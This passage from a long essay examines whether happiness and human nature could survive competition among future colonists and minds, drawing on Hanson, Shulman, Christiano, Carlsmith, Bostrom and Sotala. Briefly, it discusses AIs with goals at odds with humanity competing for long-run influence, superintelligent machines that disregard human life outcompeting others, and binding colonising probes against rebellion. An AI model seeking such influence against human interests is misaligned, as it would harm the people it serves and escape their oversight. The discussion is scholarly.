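Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists at the frontier would ignore resources that took too long to pay off, such as most of a star's light. He suggests that such a wave of colonists could have passed our solar system long ago without our noticing. Slower colonists might later use what the first ones left. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have reached about half the volume at any given time, because 0.79³ is about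 0.49. People who valued happiness could be among these slower colonists, although Hanson did not work out what later waves would do.

### Whether the race would have enough rounds

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that the assumptions behind his forecast would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. He also thought that colonists at the frontier could be happy despite their hard lives, because they would regard such lives as normal. He may be right if feelings adjust to whatever people are used to, as in Rayo and Becker's model.

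The model depends on many short trips, which give selection many rounds to act. *Space races* contrasts it with long-range settlement, where selection has less effect because there are few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses one such plan, in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. A 10-year pause before a trip of a billion light years would barely change the average speed. Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that no seed could reliably and rapidly travel even a million light years in one trip, so the dispute is partly about engineering. Even with long-range probes, colonists might race from star to star within each galaxy.

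### Spreading first and turning to welfare later

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives. The Locusts, who are resource maximisers in this report's terms, want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could delay producing welfare until they had spread, at nearly top speed, to the most distant galaxies they could reach.

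They would need to carry instructions to do this. A probe able to found an industrial civilisation already has to carry an enormous amount of information, and Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion. The engines, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data storage, so he took the loss of speed to be perhaps one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel

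10,000,000,000 × (1 − 1/1,000,000,000,000) = 9,999,999,999.99 light years

Those who value happiness would be 0.01 light years behind, which light covers in less than four days. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. If both sides started with equal shares of the frontier, each could expect to end with about half the universe. Shulman pointed out that filling half the universe with happy lives would be half as good as filling all of it.

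In the earlier example, eudaemonic agents began with 99 units and their rivals with 1, but enjoyment slowed the eudaemonic agents' growth. If they postpone that enjoyment, they grow as fast as their rivals and keep about 99 per cent of the total.

Shulman's argument depends on the reachable universe being finite. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years, which is too short a distance for a speed penalty of one in a trillion to matter. Over a trillion trillion light years, the same penalty would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them and take almost everything beyond.

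The instructions also have to be copied accurately. If they mutated as animals' genes do in every generation, a probe that skipped the final step of creating happiness might spread at the expense of the others. Shulman replied that computers can correct errors by comparing several copies of the same data, which makes significant mutations far rarer than in living things.

He also thought that the Eudaimonians would not have to waste resources for the whole race. Burning a solar system to go slightly faster makes sense while there are many galaxies left to claim. As fewer galaxies remain, the same sacrifice gains less, and nobody who valued happy lives would burn the last galaxy to be settled.

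### The patience this would take

In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that those who controlled much of the frontier at the start could control much of what remained at the end. But he thought they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind to catch up, which would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience.

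The designers would still have to want a patient probe. Suppose they value happiness less by a fraction d for each year it is delayed, and must choose one date to stop expanding and use all their resources. If resources grow with the cube of time, as in the earlier example of a growing sphere, their growth rate after t years is 3/t. The best date to stop is when this rate falls to d, which happens after 3/d years. If d is 0.1 per cent, that is 3,000 years, by which time settlers travelling at nearly the speed of light would have crossed only a small part of our galaxy. For the designers to wait 5 billion years, d would have to be less than one part in a billion. Shulman's strategy therefore suits very few people except those who care about happiness whenever it occurs.

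Hanson's 2008 essay suggests a less demanding version. Once most of the seeds have left an oasis, a few colonists could remain there without slowing the frontier much, and their descendants could fill the empty region. Even a moderately developed oasis would take a lot of resources to invade, so those who stayed could keep it. Selection would act only weakly against leaving people behind, so a fast-moving lineage could leave some behind to be happy.

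One of Shulman's commenters argued that a civilisation must conquer the universe before it enjoys itself, because otherwise it would get fat and slow and fitter aliens would eat it. He also found it bizarre to dictate what beings billions of years from now should value. But if we don't shape their values, the conquerors might see no reason to stop, and the happiness might never come. Another commenter replied that life might be so rare that no aliens are within reach, in which case the only threat to our descendants would be each other.

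The race itself might also contain suffering. A third commenter wondered whether a probe running out of energy would feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes would consist mainly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing power to support feelings, and that even if all of it supported suffering minds, the later happy lives would greatly outnumber them. This made the commenter somewhat less pessimistic, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

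### The strategy-stealing assumption

The same idea applies to competition on Earth. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers people competing with AIs whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Under this assumption, if people who care about happiness begin with 99 per cent of the resources, they should expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

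The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any mark and then follow that strategy as if she had gone second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because the players differ only in who moves first. Competitors in the real world may differ in other ways, so Christiano's version remains an assumption.

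Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a much cleverer rival's strategy. They might not understand it, or they might give their AI assistants mistaken instructions. An assistant that followed those instructions would do worse than an AI free to pursue a goal as well as it could. Christiano replied that the assistants he had in mind would not need detailed orders. People could ask them to acquire influence for people to use later, and the assistants would work out how.

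Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about how much it matters that people care about the present. Suppose the 99 per cent spend half their resources on themselves and use the other half to compete. They then have 49.5 units to their rivals' 1, so their share of the resources used to compete falls from 99 to 98 per cent. This loss happens once, whereas a lower growth rate reduces their share every year. Christiano therefore argued that short-term preferences would not change the basic result. Wei Dai replied that even a single loss could be large. If people spent 99 per cent of their resources on the present, they would have 0.99 units left, slightly less than their rivals.

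### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith thinks many discussions of competition confuse two problems. In one, competition leaves all sides worse off than they could have been. In the other, one side has a built-in disadvantage because of what it values. He criticises Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* for not separating them clearly enough.

Suppose the Eudaimonians compete with a civilisation that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. The table shows how many galaxies the Eudaimonians and their rivals, in that order, have left to use at the end.

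| | Rivals go slowly | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Eudaimonians go slowly** | 50 and 50 | 10 and 60 |
| **Eudaimonians race** | 60 and 10 | 20 and 20 |

Each side ends up with more galaxies if it races, whatever the other side does. But if both race, they burn 60 galaxies on the way and end up with only 20 each. Both would prefer an agreement to go slowly if each could trust the other to keep it. Arms races have the same structure. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone wants a solution and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

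A resource maximiser that likes to burn galaxies wouldn't sign the agreement, because it wants to race anyway and doesn't see the 60 burnt galaxies as waste. In Carlsmith's example, it might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The Eudaimonians could copy this only by destroying what they were racing for. Setting a good example by holding back would also achieve nothing. Restraint may reassure a rival that races out of fear, but this maximiser races because it likes burning galaxies.

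Whether a resource maximiser would sign the agreement depends on what exactly it wants. One that wants to own as many galaxies as possible at the end would dislike waste as much as the paperclip makers do, and could sign. Only one that values speed or consumption in itself would refuse. Carlsmith admits that he is cheating to some extent, because he can pick the rival that causes the most trouble. The process that produces real competitors may never produce such a rival.

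He thinks there is some pressure in this direction. Someone who begins to value money for its own sake has an advantage in acquiring it, because she is never tempted to stop and spend it. If this happens repeatedly, people could gradually become resource maximisers without anyone designing them to be. But a miser is still some way from a being that would burn a galaxy to save time.

### Other disadvantages of good values

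Carlsmith lists several more ways people with good values might fall behind. Some would refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when it paid. Some would have to protect frail biological humans, who would be easy targets for their enemies. Others would spend resources on making sure that their descendants shared their values, while their rivals did not care what their own descendants wanted. And some ideas may spread more easily than others, whether or not they are good.

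A strategy may also be bad in itself, for example if terrified workers turned out to be the most productive. A paperclip maker could use them without hesitation, but people who value happiness would have to either accept the suffering for the sake of later happiness or refuse and fall behind.

The assumption therefore fits some people who value happiness better than others. Someone who wants only to maximise happiness, and would do anything to achieve it, can copy nearly everything a paperclip maker does, but someone who also values honesty, fairness and the lives of people alive today can't. When a questioner asked whether such differences might hurt bad agents as often as good ones, Carlsmith agreed that a bad agent could have scruples or vulnerable dependants too. Good values might also help, since others are more willing to trade with people who keep their word. But the future still goes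 badly if even one kind of competitor with bad values has an advantage and gets the chance to use it.

Careful people may lose time as well. Suppose half of humanity wants to spend a thousand years deciding what to do with the universe, and the other half leaves at once. If no one else were travelling, the careful half would lose very little by waiting. Their final frontier, 10 billion light years away, would shrink by about 1,000 light years, reducing the volume they could reach by roughly three parts in ten million. But the others started from the same planet, so they would reach every star a thousand years earlier and could claim them all. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk considered this race to launch first one of the most serious ways the assumption could fail. Shulman's calculation avoids the problem because his two civilisations leave at about the same time.

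### Whether defence is easier than attack in space

The Eudaimonians would gain nothing from settling distant galaxies if someone else could take them. Another commenter on the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever arrived first could defend what they had with a small part of the resources already there, because an attacker would have to send a great deal across long distances. He concluded that doing nothing about resource maximisers would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

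The figure depends on who arrives first. If defence is easy, Eudaimonians and resource maximisers both keep whatever they settle. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that defence is easy, and the Eudaimonians lose everything if it isn't. If they reach 90 per cent of the galaxies first, they keep 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, on average. If they reach only 10 per cent first, they keep 8 per cent.

Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence would win in space. The commenter himself mentioned that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to use less efficient ones. In his 2008 essay, Hanson also distinguishes capturing an oasis from destroying it. He assumes that capture takes more resources than it yields, but allows that long-range weapons might make destruction practical. An attacker who wanted the resources would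 gain nothing by destroying them, but one who only wanted to remove rivals might.

Vacuum decay would be a more extreme danger. Physicists have suggested that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, destroying everything in a region that grows at nearly the speed of light. The commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that an advanced civilisation could cause this. If so, even a very small group could ruin everyone else's galaxies, and no local defence would help.

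Easy defence also has a drawback for those who value happiness, because nobody could invade a distant colony to stop it from torturing its inhabitants. Another reply to Carlsmith made this point and argued that space would need good government even if conquest were impossible.

### How bad a world of resource maximisers would be

Carlsmith hesitates to say that a world taken over by resource maximisers would be worthless. An audience member suggested that the maximisers might be quite stupid, like a blight that spreads from galaxy to galaxy. Carlsmith replied that they would probably have to fight others and solve new problems, and that stupid ones would lose to cleverer rivals. As he argued in the interview discussed earlier, the intelligence this requires might bring consciousness with it.

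He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might be connected to getting what one wants. He doubts that whatever works well is beautiful, since missiles and factories are not very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but people who cooperate with their equals are often unkind to the weak.

Competition might still leave a varied world, as it has left many species of plankton in the ocean. Which competitor wins can depend on the environment. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water and a gorilla beats a shark on land. Resource maximisers might form a changing ecosystem, and he suggests that we might feel about it as we feel about nature now, with its beauty and its cruelty. A hedonist would see no value in this variety if the maximisers felt nothing or were mostly in pain. Carlsmith thinks completely uncontrolled competition is likely enough to end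 very badly that we shouldn't just let it happen.

### Preventing dangerous types

Bostrom thinks people have only two options if competition would otherwise eliminate happiness. They could prevent agents that would outcompete eudaemonic ones from arising, or they could change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents do best.

Advanced civilisations could probably prevent copying errors. They could use the error correction that Shulman describes, and they could also encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines so that any random change would almost certainly stop the machine from working. But new types can also arise without any error. An upload might combine modules in a new way, improve her memory with unexpected effects on her character, or grow up and change her mind. To prevent this, a society might have to ban experiments and self-improvement altogether, and Bostrom thinks such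 a static world would be undesirable in itself.

Some existing people would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. He therefore thinks prevention, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, can only supplement other measures.

He also suggests a way for individuals to guard against unwanted changes to their values. Before altering her mind, an upload could copy herself and give the copy the power to reverse the alteration within a certain time. If she ended up caring only about growth, the copy could change her back. This might help people who fear losing their values, but it wouldn't stop anyone from giving theirs up deliberately.

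### Changing what pays

The other option is to change which kinds of mind are fittest. Bostrom argues that the way a society is organised partly determines who is strong, so he denies that this would mean helping the weak. A gifted burglar, for example, does well where there are no police. A society could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but it would often lose the most efficient way to do a job. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment.

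The tax need not be large at first. In the example with 99 units and 1 unit, the eudaemonic agents' wealth grew by 1 per cent a year and their rivals' by 1.5 per cent. If a government takes 0.495 per cent of the rivals' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, the rivals' growth falls to 1.005 per cent. The eudaemonic agents are 99 times as rich, so the subsidy adds only 0.005 percentage points to their growth, which also becomes 1.005 per cent. The shares then stay at 99 and 1 for as long as the policy lasts.

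Bostrom doubts that people who want happiness to survive could sustain it with their own resources. Two of his three reasons are the danger, described earlier, that powerful rivals will take their property, and the possibility that their values may drift. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation become resource maximisers, an equal number of resource maximisers would have to change the other way to offset the loss.

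His third reason is that the survival of happy beings is a public good. A million people may want such beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference. So everyone spends her money on something else and the happy beings disappear, though each person would gladly have paid into a fund if the others had too. This is a good argument for a tax, but it doesn't apply to people who want to enjoy their own lives, because they have every reason to pay for that themselves.

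### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

If only one country adopted the tax, it would still have rivals abroad. Suppose the two groups in the example live in one country and together hold 100 units, which grow at 1.005 per cent, while a foreign power with no tax starts with 1 unit and grows at 1.5 per cent. The foreign power catches up after about 930 years. Catching up might take far less time among uploads that could copy themselves in days. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because selection among countries would otherwise undo whatever each country achieved within its borders.

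A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant machine, a stable alliance of the main powers, or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks it might do very little apart from protecting its basic rules, and could allow experiments because it could step in later. He notes that people have coordinated on an ever larger scale throughout history, and considers a singleton the logical end of that trend.

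A war might produce a singleton anyway. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents and their rivals would divide neatly into two sides, since each would look for useful allies. If advanced beings could permanently bind themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might end up on the winning side, and their partners could not betray them afterwards. The alliance would then be a singleton, but only after a great deal of destruction. Bostrom thinks it would be better to form a singleton by agreement.

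The agreement might have to come before anyone left for the stars. Hanson's 2008 essay describes a crucial period that begins when competitive colonisation becomes possible. While the home region is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send faster ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, it can no longer catch them. In an email discussion with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson explained that catching colonists who had slipped ahead would be exponentially harder the further ahead they were. Wei Dai suggested that regions with a common policy might have to hurry only at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

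Bostrom's answer is to give each colonising probe a fundamental desire to follow the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require it to give its descendants the same desire. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection approached zero. That chance would have to fall quickly, because a one in a thousand chance of a successful rebellion in each generation would make a rebellion almost certain within 10,000 generations. If the number of probes increased a hundredfold with each generation, each probe's chance of rebelling would have to fall by more than a hundredfold for the total risk to fall. Bostrom adds that a singleton could put off most colonisation until it had the technology to make probes this reliable.

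Waiting need not do much harm if nobody else is colonising space, as the example of the thousand-year delay shows, but a permanent ban would be much worse. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to Phil Torres, who argued that colonising space would lead to terrible conflicts. It calls his picture of conflict largely flawed, and warns that taking such arguments too seriously might delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

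### The dangers of so much control

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Today, neighbouring states and exiles can challenge a tyranny, and a less cruel heir may inherit it. A singleton by definition has no neighbours, and if it could prevent every challenge to a good constitution, it could use the same methods to protect a bad one. For example, a world order agreed in 1700 might have protected slavery.

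Carlsmith compares those who would stop dangerous competitors from arising to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A rule against resource maximisers could be abused, because someone has to decide who counts as one. Most ambitious people care partly about power, so a ruler could easily call her opponents locusts. Carlsmith came to regret that word during the talk because it makes living beings sound like pests.

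Even a well-meaning singleton could stagnate. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which often perform badly while keeping out anyone who might do better. He says people who argue for more control usually imagine the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one. Controlling selection completely may also be impossible, because selection acts on firms, ideas and habits as well as on individuals. For example, it acts on an official whose department grows whenever she finds new threats.

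A singleton that gave up growth for happiness might meet an alien civilisation that had not. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith accepted that a fully developed civilisation of power maximisers would probably beat us or draw us into a wasteful arms race, but he guessed that life is so rare that no other civilisation is within reach. Bostrom's argument also needs something like this assumption, because a singleton that controls only our descendants is just a local power if other civilisations exist.

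Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least where it favours resource maximisers. When an audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that he was recommending the right mixture of control and freedom. But democracies can repeal a law that turns out badly, and they can learn from countries that have managed without it. A singleton would have no other countries to learn from, and it might not be able to correct its mistakes if its probes had already left with orders they could not disobey.

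## Whether human nature would survive

A singleton that set out to protect human nature from competition would first need to know what to protect. Its laws might forbid changes to the human genome but do nothing to stop people losing interest in one another. Philosophers disagree about what human nature is, and some deny that it exists.

### What human nature might be

On the most traditional account, human nature is an essence, a set of properties that every human has and that together make something human. Descartes thought the ability to arrange words in endless new ways set people apart from animals and machines. Others have suggested reason, morality, humour and the knowledge that we will die.

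The phrase has other meanings, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces to ancient Greek philosophy. It can mean whatever in us does not result from deliberate human action, the inner blueprint by which a baby develops into an adult, the adult form itself, or a standard that adults ought to meet. Someone who calls a mood-altering implant unnatural may mean only that people made it, which is also true of spectacles. Someone who means that its users would fall short of what a person should be is making an objection, but still has to argue for it.

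In 1986 the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that modern biology rules out a human essence. Biologists count an animal as a member of a species because of its descent, so a cat born without a tail is still a cat. Few traits are shared by every member of a species and found in no other species, and those that are may not last. Hull also asked why people must be essentially the same to have human rights.

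Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, agrees that there is no human essence but defends a looser idea of human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Describing it is like describing a bird in a field guide. Human nature in this sense includes walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise and the capacity to speak. Someone who can't speak is still human, and other animals may share the fear. Machery excludes the belief that water is wet, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it for themselves. He includes shame because it probably developed from an emotion that the ancestors we share with the great apes already had.

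A simpler approach is to list what every culture has. Sotala quotes a list that includes cooking, gossip, jokes, marriage, mourning and music. The origin of a practice doesn't matter, so cooking would qualify even if everyone had learned it from their parents. Sotala accepts that people will disagree about which items are fundamental, but expects most to think at least some are worth keeping.

These accounts differ on what it would take for human nature to survive. Parents might, for example, edit their children's genes to remove the capacity for grief until nobody is born with it. If grief is part of the human essence, the last human would die when the last person capable of grief did. On Machery's account, human nature would change once most people lacked the capacity, and he says explicitly that human nature can change. The list of universals would lose mourning but keep its other items.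 If Hull is right, there was no human nature to lose, and the children would be as human as their grandparents because they descend from them.

Machery's definition limits human nature to traits that evolution produced, so perfect pitch would not become part of it even if a clinic gave everyone the ability. Human nature in his sense could therefore shrink while people gained new abilities. He also denies that there is anything wrong with lacking the traits that belong to human nature, so someone who regrets the loss of grief must explain what was good about grief.

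### Species, people and values

Even if philosophers agreed on a definition of human nature, "human survival" could still refer to the species, to particular people, or to what people value. One of these can survive without the others, as in the futures below.

| Future | Does the species survive? | Do the people alive now survive? | Does what they value survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes an upload and keeps their memories and friendships | Probably not | Perhaps | Largely |
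| People go on having children, but their descendants lose all interest in friendship and music | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone dies and very similar strangers take their place | Yes | No | Largely |

Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, uses a case like the last one to argue that people are not disposable. He says that if someone painlessly killed all six billion people and immediately replaced them with six billion similar ones, the replacements would not make up for the deaths. He therefore wants as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, with vastly greater capacities than present humans, rather than simply be replaced by a new population.

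Whether an existing person could become posthuman and still be the same person depends on how much she changed. Bostrom compares this to an old puzzle about heaven. If a soul must lose most of its earthly attributes to enter heaven, a sceptic may doubt that it is still the person who died. He thinks gaining attributes threatens a person's survival less than losing them does. Education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending her existence, whereas severe brain damage might end it. If a person keeps most of her important memories, activities and feelings, extra abilities should not easily end her existence.

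Competition could favour the more dangerous kind of change. An upload that hires modules to do its thinking gains speed by giving up parts of itself, which may include those that made it a particular person. Bostrom adds that someone might accept this loss if other things she valued flourished as a result, just as people sometimes give their lives for a cause.

The survival of the species is easier to define but harder to care about for its own sake. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defines humans as members of a population of mammals that can breed with one another, and he thinks radical enhancement might create a barrier to breeding. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts this because the barrier would be mostly psychological. People who did not age might marry mainly among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. Blackford is more worried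 that enhanced and unenhanced people might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, which could lead to hostility and civil strife whether or not they could still have children together.

### Sotala's argument from constraints

Sotala argues that people have stayed recognisably human because their circumstances gave them little alternative. A fish population that settles in a dark cave loses its sight within a few thousand years, because fish that don't spend energy on useless eyes outcompete the others. He calls circumstances like the cave's darkness constraints, and he expects technology to remove many of the constraints that made human traits useful.

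People have distinct minds partly because nobody can join two brains together. If large groups could merge their thoughts and memories, and the merged groups outperformed individuals, separate people might eventually disappear. People also keep most of their desires because they can't edit them, and they do their own thinking because they can't hand all of it to unconscious software. Employers can't make a million copies of their best worker either. If people build superintelligent machines, the machines that don't have to respect human life and property may defeat those that do.

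Sotala pictures humans in a narrow region of a much larger space of possible minds. When a constraint disappears, minds can spread into a new part of that space, and selection then favours those that compete best. He thinks we might still recognise the result as once human if only one constraint disappeared, but not if many did.

Removing a constraint eliminates a trait only if keeping the trait is a disadvantage or copying errors can erode it. Eyes need energy and can get infected, so a blind fish in a dark cave has an advantage. But an upload might keep a useless love of birdsong for a million years if storing it took almost no resources and error correction preserved it. The argument is therefore strongest for traits that take up time, such as mourning, and weaker for those that take up only a little memory.

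A reader of Sotala's essay objected that human development has so far gone the other way, since plentiful food removed a severe constraint and people used some of the time it freed to make more music. Sotala can answer that plentiful food left everyone with spare resources, while copying or merging minds would introduce new competitors who used them up. Whether loosening a constraint helps or harms human nature therefore depends on how hard people have to compete afterwards.

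### The RNA experiment

Sotala's main illustration is Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that lost whatever it did not need in a test tube. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) first reported it in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They asked what would happen to RNA molecules if they only had to multiply as fast as possible.

They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. As the RNA began to multiply faster, they shortened the time between transfers, first to 15 minutes and eventually to five, so that the molecules completed first were most likely to reach the next tube.

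In nature, the virus's RNA carries instructions for making a protein coat and part of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the RNA needed no coat and the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so a molecule could lose those instructions and still be copied, and because it was shorter, it was copied faster. After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more infectious RNA. By the ninth, Mills and colleagues found no new RNA of the original size. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83 per cent of its length.

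The final molecule also multiplied about 15 times as fast as the original, because the enzyme produced 2.6 times as much RNA per minute by weight and each molecule was only 17 per cent as long (2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15). Shortening alone would have made it only about six times as fast, so Mills and colleagues inferred that selection had also made the molecule better at working with the enzyme.

Popular accounts, including Sotala's, often give more dramatic figures, with the RNA shrinking from 4,500 bases (the units that make up RNA) to 220 in 74 generations, a loss of 95 per cent. The 1967 paper gives neither number of bases, and 17 per cent of 4,500 would be about 765. The figure of 220 may come from later experiments. Each transfer also covered more than one generation, because the sample made up only about a twelfth of the new mixture and the RNA had to double between three and four times before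 the next transfer just to maintain its numbers.

### Whether minds would go the same way

The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove complicated abilities once something else serves the same purpose. But the molecules had to keep whatever the enzyme used to recognise them, since it would not have copied them otherwise. If future minds had to win other minds' trust to get work, some of our social abilities might survive for a similar reason.

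The RNA is a poor model for minds in other ways. Every extra base took time to copy, so longer molecules copied more slowly. We know of no similar link between a mind's sense of humour and its productivity. The molecules also faced the same simple test in every tube, whereas minds would probably have many different jobs and rivals.

The most obvious difference between people and a molecule that loses its coat instructions is that people can see what is coming, so an upload can refuse to give up music. Sotala replies that someone else will give it up and may end up ruling the world. If so, foresight protects human nature only if people use it to agree on common rules, or if those who refuse are not at much of a disadvantage.

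Only the experimenters had foresight in the experiment. They could have stopped after the fourth transfer, and they had chosen the rule that rewarded speed. Mills and colleagues pointed out that other selective pressures might exaggerate other features of the molecules. The experiment therefore also gives some support to Bostrom's proposal to change which traits selection favours, as long as someone can set the selective pressures on minds as the experimenters did for RNA. Sotala mentions the proposal for a singleton and expects all such efforts to fail, but he does not argue for this in detail.

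The final molecules also depended on their conditions. They could no longer direct the making of a virus, so outside the tube they could not have infected a bacterium and been copied there. Similarly, a stripped-down mind might do very well until the supplier of its language module went out of business. This risk gives a competitor some reason to keep abilities it could buy more cheaply, but only if failures are common enough to justify the extra cost.

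### Changing by small steps

Human nature could disappear even without competition if people gave it up voluntarily. Few people now want to spend the rest of their lives in motionless bliss. But Sotala imagines someone who is having a bad day and edits her brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems slightly less unappealing, so she makes another small edit, and she may continue until she does nothing but feel satisfied.

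Suppose Ruth spends 20 hours a week with friends and her usual mood is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each edit raises her mood by 0.1 and reduces the time she wants to spend with friends by 5 per cent. The first edit reduces that time by only an hour a week. After 50 edits, her mood is 10 and she sees her friends for about an hour and a half a week. She might have agreed to each edit separately, although she would have refused all 50 if someone had offered them together.

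Ruth may have lost track of how much the edits had changed her overall. If so, she could avoid the problem by comparing herself after each edit with how she was at the start. But her standards may also have changed, in which case better records would not help. After 30 edits, she might look at the whole sequence, remember exactly how much she used to enjoy her friends, and think she had been foolish to spend so much time on them.

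The fact that the earlier Ruth would object does not prove that the change is bad. Most ten-year-olds would dislike how adults spend their weekends, but that does not make growing up bad. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if we can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes the standards by which we judge it. She asks whether someone deciding whether to have such an experience should go by her present preferences or the ones she will have afterwards.

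Blackford thinks people manage choices that may change their values, such as becoming a parent or a doctor, because they already value some openness to such changes and have watched others make the same choices. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so people who chose it would have no one to learn from. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and reviewing each stage before deciding on the next.

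Going slowly should help people notice unexpected harms, such as an implant that damages memory. It would do less to prevent the kind of drift that worries Sotala, because the people who assess the results at each stage will already have changed. A society that reviewed its mood edits every ten years might approve of them every time, as Ruth did.

Bostrom mentions a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis that gives Ruth a better test. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The edited Ruth's approval therefore does not settle whether permanent bliss was a value for the original Ruth, because the edits changed her dispositions instead of informing them. But the test is hard to carry out, because she might have to feel permanent bliss for a while to become fully acquainted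 with it, and that could change what she wanted just as the edits did.

### Keeping a way back

Bostrom suggests that an upload could let a trusted agent, such as a copy of herself, reverse her edits. This would protect her only if she chose the right agent. If Ruth makes a new copy before each edit, every copy will see a loss of only 5 per cent from what it is used to, and may approve. A copy made before the first edit will see by the tenth that her 20 hours a week have fallen to 12, and it can change her back.

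But the original copy might also stop her from growing up. It has missed everything she has learned since, and few adults would want to ask their 15-year-old selves for permission to marry. Ruth could leave the copy unedited but let it learn from ordinary experience, so that it might change its mind for good reasons. She could also limit its veto to a few things she never wants to lose, such as caring about other people.

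Reversal is also harder to justify if the edited Ruth objects. She may say that she is happy, that the agreement was a mistake, and that undoing the edits would destroy the person she has become. If the edits turned her into someone else, as Bostrom thinks large subtractions might, she has a point. A time limit would reduce this problem, because there would be less of a new life to undo, but some edits might take years to show their effects.

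Even a perfect way to restore an earlier self would protect only those who used it. Mills and colleagues kept frozen samples from each stage of their experiment, so they could return to an earlier form of the RNA. If they had put the original back in a tube with its descendants under the same conditions, the descendants would presumably have outcompeted it again. An upload restored to her former self would face the same competitors, and she might soon have the same reasons to change.

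### Whether the loss would matter

People who want to limit enhancement often think something more important depends on human nature. Blackford includes Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass among the leading "bioconservatives". Fukuyama, a political scientist, has argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could undermine. Kass, a physician and bioethicist, has argued that our repugnance at some uses of biotechnology may contain wisdom that we can't fully put into words.

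Hull's question about rights is a problem for Fukuyama. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia have rights, although they lack many typical human abilities. If rights depend on the ability to suffer or make plans, posthumans and unenhanced people could both have them. But Fukuyama may still be right about politics. People might find it harder to treat each other as equals if some lived for a thousand years and others for eighty, even if philosophers could prove that they had the same rights.

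History gives us some reason to distrust repugnance. Blackford points out that if earlier generations could have predicted the future, they might have prevented changes in values that many of us now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos. This argument relies on our present values to judge the changes, and our descendants could use it to defend almost anything they had come to like. The argument shows that repugnance can be wrong, but not that we should ignore it.

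Buchanan, another philosopher, argues that we can judge some parts of human nature to be good and others bad, so our standard of goodness must be partly independent of it. He sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do so without endangering the good ones. Some parts are hard to defend. Natural selection does little to remove genes that harm people after they have finished having children, which helps to explain why our bodies decay with age. Sotala himself gives the example of the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a painful disease, so malaria is a constraint that has kept the disease common, and few people would regret losing both.

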